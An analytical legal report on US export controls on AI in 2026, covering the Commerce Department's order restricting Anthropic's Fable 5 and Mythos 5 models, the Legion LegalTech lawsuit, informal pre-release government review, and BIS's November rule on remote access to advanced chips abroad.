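Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The section allows the department to act by informing a single company that it needs a licence, so the order took a permitted form. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public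 comment period.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had followed the required process. The first signatory of the published letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), was Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said BIS does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments for an is-informed letter, although those departments review licence applications.

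That is a reasonable answer for BIS's usual letters, which rely on its end-use controls. It does not settle the representatives' question, because the provision on emerging technologies has its own process. The department could cite its 2018 request for public comments on emerging technologies, which listed AI, but that request covered a very broad field and came years before these models existed.

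The other provision was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS require a licence for specific transactions when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it worldwide.

The best defence of this choice is that spies can hide their identity. A Russian agency could open an account through a Canadian company, and Anthropic might never find out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but says that a worldwide requirement on this ground has no precedent.

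The order matched the rule's purpose poorly, even if the concern was real. Lutnick did not explain which uses by military intelligence he meant, and he restricted people Anthropic knew well, such as its own foreign employees. BIS's earlier letters had typically told chip companies that they needed a licence to deal with particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An order that covered users from the listed countries and required checks for intermediaries would have matched the rule's purpose much better.

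BIS also requires US persons to get a licence before supporting military intelligence bodies in those countries, even when no export is involved. Lutnick did not base the order on this rule, which could have stopped Anthropic from knowingly serving a Russian spy agency but not from serving a Canadian law firm.

The two provisions he did use apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so they help the government only if letting someone use a model counts as one of those.

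### What Anthropic might have exported

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, something does leave the United States, but it is the answer and not the model.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as a controlled item, because anyone who has them can run a copy. BIS did not need to put them on its control list first, since section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR. Sending the weights to an Anthropic data centre in Canada would be an ordinary export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers might include the people needed to fix the flaw.

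Lutnick named the models in the letter but did not mention their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item. The definition lists "models" as a form that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

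To cover ordinary users, the government had to treat access to a model as a release of it. In 2014, BIS had taken the opposite view of software used online. In 2016, it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nobody has yet revealed anything. On that reasoning, BIS could not treat the mere possibility that a user might get Fable 5 to disclose something sensitive as a release.

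The Harvard Law Review essay compares an AI model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. Under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States a copy of object code is not a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat letting that person use a program without a copy as a deemed export. The comparison is strongest for the student in Texas and weaker for someone in Toronto, because sending object code abroad can still be an export, although the person in Toronto never received the program either.

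A better theory for the government is that the model's answers can be controlled exports. If Fable 5 told a user in Toronto how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would have sent it abroad. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably covers such answers. BIS had left this possibility open in its 2014 opinion.

This theory could justify an order to block certain answers, but it does not easily justify a ban on all foreign use. Most answers, such as a summary of a contract, contain no controlled technology. BIS also exempts some information exchanged to report or repair software flaws, which is close to what Anthropic said the jailbreak had produced. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from foreigners. That argument depends on the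 disputed facts about the flaw.

The government might also argue that users can copy a model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a huge number of the original model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign companies such as DeepSeek do this, which helps the government's case. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the EAR do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so limits on heavy use and checks on large customers would address it more directly than a ban on foreigners.

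The table shows when Anthropic would have needed a licence under the order, depending on what counts as the export.

| Situation | The weights | Any use of the model | Controlled technology in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Yes, if they count as technology | Yes | No |
| A Canadian lawyer in Toronto has Fable 5 summarise a contract | No | Yes | No |
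| A Canadian student in Texas uses Fable 5 to plan an essay | No | Yes | No |
| A user in Toronto gets controlled instructions for building a hacking tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company in Beijing asks millions of ordinary questions to copy the model | No | Yes | No |

Only the broadest reading supports Lutnick's order, and BIS's earlier statements contradict that reading more clearly than any other. An agency can change its position, but BIS had left its three cloud opinions on its website. Mayer Brown also treats the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the department lacked the power, although an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law allows.

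The department could have strengthened its position by publishing a temporary classification for models with certain abilities, as Mayer Brown suggests. Other developers would then have known which models worried the government. The classification would not have solved the main problem, because a listed item still needs a licence only when somebody exports or transfers it.

### Published software and informational materials

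Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exception for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, since Fable 5 was available to the public. The government could reply that Anthropic published a service and kept the model secret. But that reply is hard to maintain if using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, because Anthropic had then arguably made the model available to anyone who wanted it. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

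The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. The legal-technology company Legion LegalTech argued in court that this protection covered Fable 5 and its answers. But the Treasury has long read the protection as covering only works that already exist, and Fable 5 writes its answers on request. The protection also limits powers under IEEPA, whereas Lutnick had relied on a different law, ECRA.

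It would matter more if the government used IEEPA instead, to avoid the argument about exports. But the president would need an emergency that covers the situation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that an existing emergency, over foreign threats to American information technology, is unsuitable because it was designed for imports and for specific foreign adversaries. A government that wanted to ban the service openly could follow the EU, whose sanctions on Russia name AI services.

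### The Legion suit and the limits of court review

Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

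The suit was still pending a week later, when Lutnick lifted the order and Legion could use the model again. The suit seems to have produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the government withdraws the disputed order. Legion could have replied that the government might issue such an order again, and that Lutnick had reserved the right in his letter of 26 June to tighten the restrictions.

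Legion's case would have been hard to win even if the order had stayed in force. Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court cancel a decision that is unlawful, arbitrary or poorly explained. ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from this kind of review. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted completely outside its powers, but judges rarely accept the second argument.

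The federal appeal court in Washington applied this strict test in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. The court refused to suspend the listing, holding that the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute and probably could not do so.

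Legion had a somewhat better argument, because ECRA defines "export" and the order seems to go beyond that definition. The government could answer that the definition does not mention online use, so the order did not violate any clear prohibition. That reading would probably lose under ordinary review, but it might survive under this test, because a court could think BIS was wrong about the law and still leave its order in place.

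A constitutional claim would avoid that test. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Customers might also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that the government was preventing them from receiving information. Courts have not settled how far it protects an AI model's answers, and judges often defer to the government when it cites national security.

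Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block a permit system for AI models if it had no plausible basis in a statute. The June order was harder to block because Commerce cited a statute that limits what judges can review. The order also ended too quickly for a normal lawsuit. Anthropic lost the use of its best models within hours, and even an urgent request to a judge can take days or weeks.

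### Questions from Congress

Liccardo and his colleagues asked 12 questions, including what evidence Lutnick had of a military intelligence risk and whether unrestricted models from other developers had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions.

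At the July hearing, Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

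If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency worldwide ban. The government might still have worried about the one weakness that Amazon found, since safeguards can be strong overall and fail in an important case. But it could have explained this to Congress, if necessary in the classified briefing that the four representatives had offered to hold. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules.

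### Allies and customers

Unlike the sanctions cases of 2025, the June order affected customers in friendly countries whom nobody had accused of anything. It therefore supported European fears of a "kill switch" more strongly than the Khan case had.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). French and Dutch politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for more control over AI at home, as AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports.

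Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). The Next Web notes that the EU had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service on its own. A promise to fight such orders in court, like Microsoft's, would have been of little use because this order took effect immediately.

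European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. At first the order affected everyone equally, because Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too. The complaint became stronger on 26 June, when American organisations on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5 again, even through their foreign employees, while allied governments still had to wait. A Frankfurt bank that used the model to find weaknesses in its own software was worse off than a New York bank, whatever its security record.

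Europe did not have an easy alternative. The Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act only nine days before the order, and The Decoder cites a shortage of large data centres and power plants, and lagging European AI companies. Hosting Fable 5 in a German cloud data centre would not have kept it available if Anthropic still controlled the model. Customers could have kept using a model whose weights they had already downloaded, but it would probably have been less capable than Fable 5.

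The Trump administration had a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order also undermined this programme by confirming foreign governments' distrust.

The cloud companies' warning about competitiveness is more convincing here than it was for chips. China could not make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's, but anyone who only needed to find the flaws in the Amazon report could have used Kimi K2.7. The order therefore gave some customers a reason to try a Chinese model without preventing them from finding those flaws. It is much less clear that many customers left for good, since the models returned within three weeks and American competitors offered strong models throughout.

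In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality. A company could check its own staff more easily than Anthropic could check the public. But American employment law restricts treating workers differently because of their citizenship, so an employer could not safely limit AI tools to Americans.

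### Release at the government's request

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary testing system. Under it, developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Trump explicitly denied that this created a licensing requirement.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. According to Axios, OpenAI said that reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

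No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models within hours. Anthropic's experience made the request to wait much harder to refuse, even if a court might eventually rule the government's tools unlawful. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

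Critics with quite different politics called this licensing. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary approval system. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, accepted that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but asked Congress for a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and proper court review. His *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published in the online journal Lawfare in October, repeated the charge.

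The description fairly captures how companies had to behave, but the arrangement lacked most of what makes a licensing system usable. An applicant for an ordinary export licence can at least look up the rule and appeal a refusal within the department. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner wrote in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

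Foreign customers had even less information. A British hospital choosing an American model could not find out whether the US government had approved it for use abroad, or what might lead officials to change their minds. Anthropic had asked for a transparent process set out in a statute. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Under the informal system, developers got advance warning of the government's concerns but had no decision they could challenge in court if they disagreed.

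## The US rule on remote access of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted Anthropic's models in June through a private letter, but it restricted chips through a published rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other D:5 countries, but it does not require a licence for logging in to the data centre.

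Under the same rule, most companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, no matter who will use them.

### What section 744.24 requires

The main control is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered item if it knows the item is going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere abroad.

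The rule covers the advanced chips that BIS already controlled, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers servers that BIS lists under another heading, such as encryption, if they contain these chips. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

The usual minimum of 25 per cent American content for foreign-made products does not apply under section 744.24. Suppose a Japanese company builds a prefabricated data centre in which American chips make up 20 per cent of the value. It could normally ship the data centre to Malaysia without considering the EAR, but section 744.24 still covers the chips inside if the company knows about the forbidden use.

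The test is what the supplier knows, or is aware is highly probable, at the time of the transaction. BIS also expects exporters, chip factories and data centres to check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country controls them or has a stake in them, even through other companies. This goes further than the licence requirement. If a Chinese shareholder owns 20 per cent of a Thai customer, no licence is needed because the customer's headquarters and parent are still Thai, but the operator should know about the shareholder.

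The headquarters test applies regardless of where the customer's own users are. ByteDance planned to use rented chips in Malaysia partly for customers outside China, and those chips would still count. A German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary would probably count as well, because its own head office is in China.

BIS also covers "indirect access". If a Thai company rents the thousand H100s in Johor and sublets them to the Chinese company, the operator is providing indirect access. The words "to or for" seem to go further, and could cover a contractor in Singapore that trains a model on the Chinese company's behalf, even if nobody at the Chinese company logs in.

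It is less clear whether the rule covers a finished chatbot. Every answer takes computing power, so a data centre running a popular chatbot arguably provides computing power to the chatbot's Chinese corporate users. But those users do not control any machines, and BIS wrote the rule about access to computing power, not access to models.

The control is much broader than BIS's guidance of May 2025. BIS now wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a supplier can need a licence even if it knows of no military purpose.

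However, BIS will review applications for remote access case by case rather than refuse them all. It would normally refuse a licence to sell the thousand H100s to the Chinese company's own subsidiary in Johor, so the company still has a better chance of renting the chips than of buying them.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

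An operator can therefore rent 757 H100s to the Chinese company without reaching the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is about 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3.

Companies usually install these chips in servers that hold eight each. The threshold equals about 95 servers with H100s but only 42 with B200s, and the number of servers will fall further as chips get faster unless BIS raises the threshold.

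| Rental to the Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Johor | 11.1 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s in Johor | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 300 B200s in Johor | 10.8 million | No |
| 400 B200s in Johor | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two separate sites | 6.3 million per site | No |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million together | Yes |

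The large deals of 2025 and 2026 far exceed the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 45 times the threshold, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to rent come to 108 times.

TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more computing than one that rents 1,000 for eight months, but only the second rental needs a licence. At full speed, 700 H100s would take about 167 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore train a fairly large model on a rental below the threshold, though not one of the largest.

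The treatment of linked sites is meant to stop operators from splitting a large rental into small ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Two buildings in different countries can meet this description.

A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of more than nine times the threshold. These chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. They would work well for running a finished model, since each site can serve its users independently.

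BIS's explanation leaves some doubt about whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to different Chinese customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. If it applies to all of them together, the second rental would already need a licence. Morrison Foerster seems to assume the stricter reading, since it suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues for public comments.

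### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The operator can therefore rent all thousand H100s to the Chinese company in Johor without a licence under section 744.24 if the company is training a model to recommend shoes, but needs one if the model is a general chatbot.

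This makes the control better suited to its purpose and easier to defend under the protective ground for jurisdiction. It also makes the control harder to enforce, because an IaaS operator usually cannot see what its chips are computing. A customer could run a product recommendation system during the day and train a language model at night. The operator could ask the customer for a written promise, or watch for patterns in electricity use and network traffic that look like large-scale training, but neither would be conclusive.

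The distinction may also become harder to draw. Some recommendation systems are built on the same kind of model as a chatbot, and a company that trains such a system can adapt it for other work later.

### Licensing the chip

BIS's November rule applies to the shipment of chips to the data centre, which is an export or reexport by any definition. The customer's remote access only determines whether that shipment needs a licence. Lutnick's June order, by contrast, depended on treating the use of a model as an export.

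This is a strong legal basis for new shipments. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports and reexports, and BIS's older end-use control for supercomputers in China works in the same way. The rule is also consistent with BIS's 2009 opinion, which treated renting out computing power as a service but said that conditions on exported hardware could bind a cloud company. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule does not "entirely upend" BIS's earlier position but narrows it considerably.

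The method has a large gap, though. If an American cloud company buys H100s in the United States and installs them in Virginia, it has not exported them or made an in-country transfer, which can only happen in a foreign country. The rule therefore doesn't seem to stop the company from renting those chips to the same Chinese customer, and BIS says its concern is computing power in "foreign data centers".

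The government may see some advantage in this. American courts and investigators have full authority over a data centre in Virginia, and sanctions could end the service at once. But a Chinese company can train the same model there, so the gap is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping such companies from using advanced American chips to train advanced models. Closing it would probably require a power to control access itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published before the rule, describes the Remote Access Security Act as an attempt to bring some foreign access to computers in the United States under export law. The gap that Latham & Watkins say many people perceive in BIS's powers has therefore narrowed but not closed.

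### Can an operator transfer chips that it keeps?

The legal basis is weaker once the chips have been delivered. Suppose the Johor operator bought its thousand H100s in 2024 and has rented them to Malaysian banks. In December 2026 the banks leave and the Chinese company rents the whole cluster. The chips stay where they are, and the operator still owns and runs them. BIS nonetheless says the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer" must get a licence first.

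BIS can argue that the definition of an in-country transfer covers any change in end use or end user and does not mention possession. If a Malaysian factory buys an American machine tool to make car parts and later uses it to make missile parts, the factory has changed the end use without giving the machine to anyone. If that did not count as a transfer, a buyer could escape most end-use controls by waiting until after delivery to change the use.

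The operator can reply that its use of the chips has not changed, because it rented out computing power before and still does. In 2009, BIS treated what customers did with rented machines as the customers' responsibility. The Chinese company is also not clearly a new end user, because the EAR define an end user as someone who receives the item.

BIS could answer that its rule makes service to such companies a separate end use, and that it may classify end uses by how dangerous they are. But if a Thai company and a Chinese company each rent the cluster to forecast the weather, the use is identical in ordinary language and only the customer differs. The rule then works like a control on who uses the chips, so BIS has the weaker argument on that point.

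The argument that a transfer has occurred is probably strongest where one Chinese company reserves a particular group of chips for months, which is close to taking them over. It is weakest where thousands of customers share a cluster and the Chinese companies' share passes 12 million TPP on a busy afternoon. A customer that rents 700 H100s and then adds 100 under the same contract falls in between. BIS would treat the expansion as the start of a forbidden use, even though neither the customer nor its work has changed.

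The operator would have trouble getting a court to decide the question in advance. Like Legion in June, it would have to show that BIS had violated a clear limit in the statute, and a definition that includes any change in end use does not provide one. The operator would have a better chance in a criminal case, where prosecutors would have to prove that a transfer took place.

The objection from international law is also stronger here than for new shipments. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies whether or not the company holding the chips was a party to the original sale. The operator in Johor may have bought its chips second-hand, before the rule existed, without promising anything. European companies were in the same position under the pipeline order of 1982, although the United States can point to a security purpose this time.

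### Rentals that began before the rule

A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold to such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to keep doing so. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

This part of the rule is the hardest to fit into the definition of a transfer, because the customer, the chips and the work are the same on 18 February as on 16 February. That may explain why BIS threatens future restrictions in this passage instead of calling the continued service a violation. BIS does not need to prove a violation to refuse an operator's next licence or to impose a new licence requirement by is-informed letter. An operator that must replace its chips every few years may comply because of the threat alone.

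An operator must obtain the licence within 90 days, but BIS's procedures generally allow the agency up to 90 days, not counting pauses, to decide an application or refer it to the President. An operator that spends a month collecting ownership records could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS keeps to its schedule. Some of these rental contracts run for five to seven years, so an operator that stops the service may have to pay the customer damages. Local courts might not accept American law as an excuse, just as the court in The Hague did not accept it from Sensor in 1982.

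Suppliers got a smaller concession. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can continue under a 30-day exception if they meet certain conditions.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about whether earlier deployments were lawful "significant but contestable". BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. The word "for" plainly covers chips that such a company buys. If it also covers chips that an operator buys to rent to such a company, many shipments since November 2023 may have been illegal.

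The broad reading has some merit where an operator bought a whole cluster for one Chinese tenant under a contract signed beforehand. But BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was a service, and it would have had much less need for a new rule if the old one already covered these rentals. BIS also said in its press release that the rule addresses an "evolving technological landscape", which suggests that the conduct was not already forbidden.

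BIS's May 2026 guidance, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), let data centres keep using chips that might have arrived without a required licence. It left open whether renting to a Chinese company had made a licence necessary.

Companies could face civil penalties for old rentals, because the government generally has five years to seek them. An accused company could argue that BIS never gave it fair notice, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would be good evidence. This defence would be weaker if the company had concealed who the tenant was.

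### What BIS repealed and kept

The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. It removes the worldwide licence requirement, several exemptions that companies could have used, and the national allocations, which would have limited how many chips countries such as Poland could buy.

Because BIS also removed the control on model weights, the rule restricts the machines that train a model but not the finished model. If the Chinese company in Johor completes its training before the operator's deadline, it can download the weights to China and keep using them. A refusal to renew the rental would affect only the company's next model.

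BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, BIS would have had a much weaker claim over the H100s in Johor, which TSMC made in Taiwan. BIS also kept an exemption that lets companies send advanced chips abroad for certain manufacturing purposes.

The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a contract manufacturer such as TSMC is meant for AI data centres, and therefore needs a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to do so when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This will make it harder for a Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips to replace them with chips of its own design made in Taiwan.

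### A BIS rule written by others

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a small group in the administration working on the rule in the summer of 2026. By November, the Commerce Department was under criticism over its export controls, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer that criticism.

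The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's name for AI. BIS said in the release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

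This probably does not make the rule invalid. Agencies often take instructions from the White House, and the Commerce Department issued the rule under its own statutory powers. But BIS has to process the applications, answer companies' questions and decide what the threshold means for a cluster with many customers. Its licensing staff will interpret a text that other departments drafted, and companies may reasonably be unsure whose interpretation counts.

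BIS also left no room for outside advice before the rule took effect. It put the text on public display on 16 November, and the rule was in force three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act lets the department skip the usual notice and comment. This makes sense for export controls, because a long warning would let companies rush to ship chips before a ban. The case is weaker for technical questions that BIS could have discussed with operators beforehand, such as when two data centres count as linked. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change the rule.

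### What the rule costs and whether BIS can enforce it

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology had called remote access a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls, but warned that such restrictions involve trade-offs with competitiveness and innovation, and that controlling access would mean more customer checks.

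The cost of those checks depends heavily on how BIS counts. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, operators need to investigate only large ones. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip per hour, the smallest H100 rental above the threshold would bring in

758 × 2 × 8,760 ≈ 13.3 million dollars a year,

and an operator can afford to research a customer of that size. If all Chinese customers count together, the operator has to establish the ownership of small customers as well, which is closer to the burden that web-hosting companies complained about in 2024.

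For cloud operators, losing the customers may cost more than checking them. Nvidia began pressing operators before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction that "it will definitely hurt business".

An operator can meet Nvidia's reported limit but exceed the BIS threshold, or the reverse. An operator with 100,000 H100s could earn 40 per cent of its revenue from Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, while exceeding the BIS threshold about 50 times over. A small operator whose only customer is a Chinese company renting 700 H100s would be below the BIS threshold but far over Nvidia's limit. An operator that wants a steady supply of chips has to meet both.

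The usual argument about competitiveness is weaker here, as it is for the Remote Access Security Act, because section 744.24 applies to both American and foreign operators. The lost sales will fall mostly on operators in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity, and on chip designers if those operators order fewer chips. Some of the business could move to American cloud companies if Chinese customers rent in the United States instead.

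Enforcement depends on what BIS can find out. Ownership is the easiest fact to conceal, because a Chinese company can set up a chain of companies in countries with secret registers and have the last one sign the contract. An operator that ignores obvious signs, such as a new Thai company with no staff signing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, would probably have "knowledge" under the EAR. If the customer has thoroughly deceived the operator, the operator probably would not have knowledge, in which case it would not have needed a licence.

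Where the host country does not allow inspections, BIS can ask Nvidia and server makers for their sales records, compare these with an operator's stated customers, and cut off chip supplies to operators whose answers are inconsistent with the records. This should work better against large companies that need regular deliveries than against an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

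Since 19 November, companies have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under an arms embargo.

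This requirement applies whatever the chips will be used for. The Singaporean-owned operator needs a licence for its next shipment to Johor even if it intends to rent every chip to a Malaysian bank.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. According to Stan, the reports are monthly. Other requirements still apply, so an American company in Johor needs a licence under section 744.24 if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

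| Operator in Johor | Customer for 1,000 new H100s | Licence because of Malaysia? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean-owned | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Singaporean-owned | Chinese company training a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned | Malaysian bank | No, if the supplier reports | No |
| American-owned | Chinese company training a chatbot | No, if the supplier reports | Yes |

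A security argument for the exemption is that the United States can search an American company's offices, question its executives and fine it at home, which makes the company less likely to let chips disappear. But the same argument applies, with less force, to a Japanese or German operator whose own government cooperates with Washington. The Diffusion Rule had allowed companies from 18 partner countries to apply for the same broad approval as American ones. The November rule gives them no comparable exemption in these five countries.

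The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. An American operator can promise a Malaysian bank new chips as soon as Nvidia can deliver them, while a local competitor has to wait for BIS approval and may be refused. Cloud companies had argued for years that American controls would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. In these five countries the new rule may do the opposite, at least while there is no good substitute for American chips. The rule also makes it harder for the United States to convince other governments that the controls are purely about security.

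### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences it lists for them include import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

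BIS already has the power to do most of this. It can change its licence requirements and add companies to its list, and a state is generally free to decide which countries get its exports. Import restrictions are different because the Export Control Reform Act covers exports. Another US law lets the President restrict imports from a person who violates national security export controls, but it targets the violator, not every exporter in the same country. A restriction on all Malaysian goods would need a separate legal basis. Malaysia could challenge it under World Trade Organization rules, and the United States would probably argue that national security justified it.

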